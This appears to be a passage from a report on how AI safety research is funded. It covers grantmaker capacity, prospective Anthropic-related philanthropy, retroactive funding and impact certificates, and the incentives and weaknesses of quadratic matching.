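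Public programmes are smaller. Britain's AI Security Institute started its Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers, and the country's research agency, ARIA, set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on making AI controllable, including about $100 million at government safety institutes. Fox proposed a Global Alignment Fund backed by governments. He calculated that total spending would rise almost tenfold if 11 countries that have or plan government safety institutes added 1% of their public research budgets. Governments that moved existing computer-science grants into the fund would add much less.

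### Can grantmakers handle the money?

Far more charitable money may be coming. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would together have about $370 billion to give away. Giving away 10% a year would come to $37 billion, according to TNW. Anthropic's seven founders say they will donate 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund (Pollard (2026), *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). At the company's $1.5 trillion valuation, that 5% would be worth $75 billion.

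Only part of this money will go to AI safety, since the donors also care about global health, animal welfare and other causes. The founders can also withdraw their pledges, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), and the value of those pledges depends on Anthropic's share price. If the price halved, the founders' $112 billion would become $56 billion. Most employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The donors may also have a conflict of interest, because a campaign to slow AI development could reduce the value of the shares that fund it. They may therefore be more willing to fund technical research.

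Many people in the field argued in 2026 that it has too few grantmakers to spend such sums well. The funders in the *Bulletin* together have about 110 full-time staff working on AI safety. Coefficient expects to give about $14 million per employee this year. If a tenth of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to AI safety, funders would need about 260 more people to give it away at that rate. Coefficient's recent growth suggests that staff have been in short supply. It tripled its technical safety team in about a year, and the team's grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million. Coefficient judged that each dollar did about as much good as before.

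*From a grants economy to a gifts economy* disputes this diagnosis. It argues that even a thousand times as many grantmakers couldn't spend the money well, because there aren't enough talented people and good ideas to fund. It proposes giving money to promising people without asking for a detailed plan. Such gifts might attract researchers funders would never have found, but it would be very hard to tell which of them would have done the work anyway.

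Both diagnoses could be right at different scales of funding. Coefficient found more good projects when it went from $40 million to $140 million, but that is weak evidence of what would happen at $4 billion. If talent is the limit, more money may mostly raise the salaries of people who already work on safety. That would largely transfer money to them and add little research until higher pay attracted newcomers. Prizes would save grantmakers some work, since one panel can award $100 million as easily as $1 million, but people with the same scarce expertise would still have to write the rules and judge the entries.

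Independent funders also face what *From a grants economy to a gifts economy* calls "funder chicken". If two of them like the same $1 million project, each would rather spend its money elsewhere and let the other pay, so the project may wait a long time for funding. The funding platform Manifund has tried assurance contracts, under which donors pay only if enough others promise to contribute. This removes the fear of giving to a project that never raises enough to start, but a donor may still hope that the others will contribute enough without it.

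### Paying after the fact

A funder may find it easier to recognise good work than to predict it. Under retroactive funding, it pays for finished projects that turned out to be valuable. Network Goods' *Defining Impact Funding Systems (IFSs)* lists this alongside grants and bounties as a way to pay for work in fields such as AI safety. The funder has to announce its plans early, because a surprise payment can't change finished work, though it may lead people to expect another.

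Researchers still need income while they work. An impact certificate lets them sell a share of any future payment to an investor, who pays now and takes the risk that the project fails. Suppose a funder will pay $1 million if a project succeeds. An investor who thinks it has a 30% chance could pay up to $300,000 for the whole certificate. Investors then do some of the grantmakers' work of choosing projects, and they lose money if they choose badly.

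*Manifund x AI Worldviews* (Austin and Weinberg, 2023) announced a small trial in AI safety in March 2023. Open Philanthropy was running an essay contest with $225,000 in prizes, and Manifund let authors sell shares of their possible winnings. In the announcement's example, an author sells 20% of her winnings for $1,000, which values her entry at $5,000. If the entry won $20,000, the investor would receive $4,000. The main purpose was to let authors earn something even if they lost, so Manifund offered to buy 5% of every serious entry for $50. The announcement recommended selling 10–20% in all.

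Manifund doesn't appear to have published an assessment of whether the trial led anyone to write an essay they would not otherwise have written. This would have been hard to tell, because Open Philanthropy had announced the prizes before the certificates existed. An author is also unlikely to spend months on an essay just to sell 5% of it for $50.

The main danger of impact certificates is that investors share in a project's benefits but not in the harm it does. Suppose a $200,000 project has a 50% chance of producing $1 million of benefits and a 50% chance of doing $3 million of harm, perhaps because its findings help someone build a dangerous system. Society would lose $1.2 million on average. But if a retroactive funder pays $1 million for success and nothing for failure, an investor can expect to receive $500,000 on average, for a profit of $300,000. The certificate market would therefore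 fund a project that a sensible grantmaker would refuse.

The funder could avoid this by paying only the project's expected value when it began, which in this case is zero. But it would then have to make the difficult forecast that retroactive funding was supposed to spare it, though with more information and no deadline. The funder could also require investors to deposit $3 million to cover possible harm. Few investors would tie up that much money for a $200,000 project, and no deposit would be large enough to cover a catastrophe.

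### Matching gifts from many donors

Another way to share out a large fund is to let small donors decide where it goes. Under quadratic matching, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed in 2018, a project that receives gifts of c₁, c₂ and so on gets a total of

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

and the matching fund pays the difference between this total and the gifts. If 25 people give $100 each, the sum of the square roots is 250, so the project gets $62,500. The donors have given $2,500 of that and the fund adds $60,000. If one person gives $2,500, the formula returns $2,500 and the fund adds nothing. An ordinary match treats the two cases alike. At three to one, the highest rate Anthropic offers its employees according to Canelakes, the match would be $7,500 in both.

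The formula is meant to correct free riding. When 25 people benefit equally from a project, each gets only 4% of the benefit from a dollar they give, so they give too little. With the match, another dollar from one of the 25 donors brings the project about $25. The donor's 4% share of that benefit is worth about as much as the full benefit of one unmatched dollar, so each donor has a reason to give what would be best for the group.

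That works only if the fund can pay the full match. If it can afford just a tenth of the $60,000, another donated dollar brings the project only about $3.40, and donors again give too little. Cheating is also very profitable. One person could open 25 accounts, give $100 from each, and draw $60,000 from the fund to a project of their choice, so the fund has to check that donors are different people and aren't acting together.

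The method suits AI safety poorly because donors have to understand what they are paying for. A technical project that only 25 specialists can judge might be worth far more than one that appeals to 2,500 people, but if each person gave $100, the popular project's match would be about 10,000 times as large. A funder could let only qualified researchers take part, but many of them would be judging their own colleagues' work.
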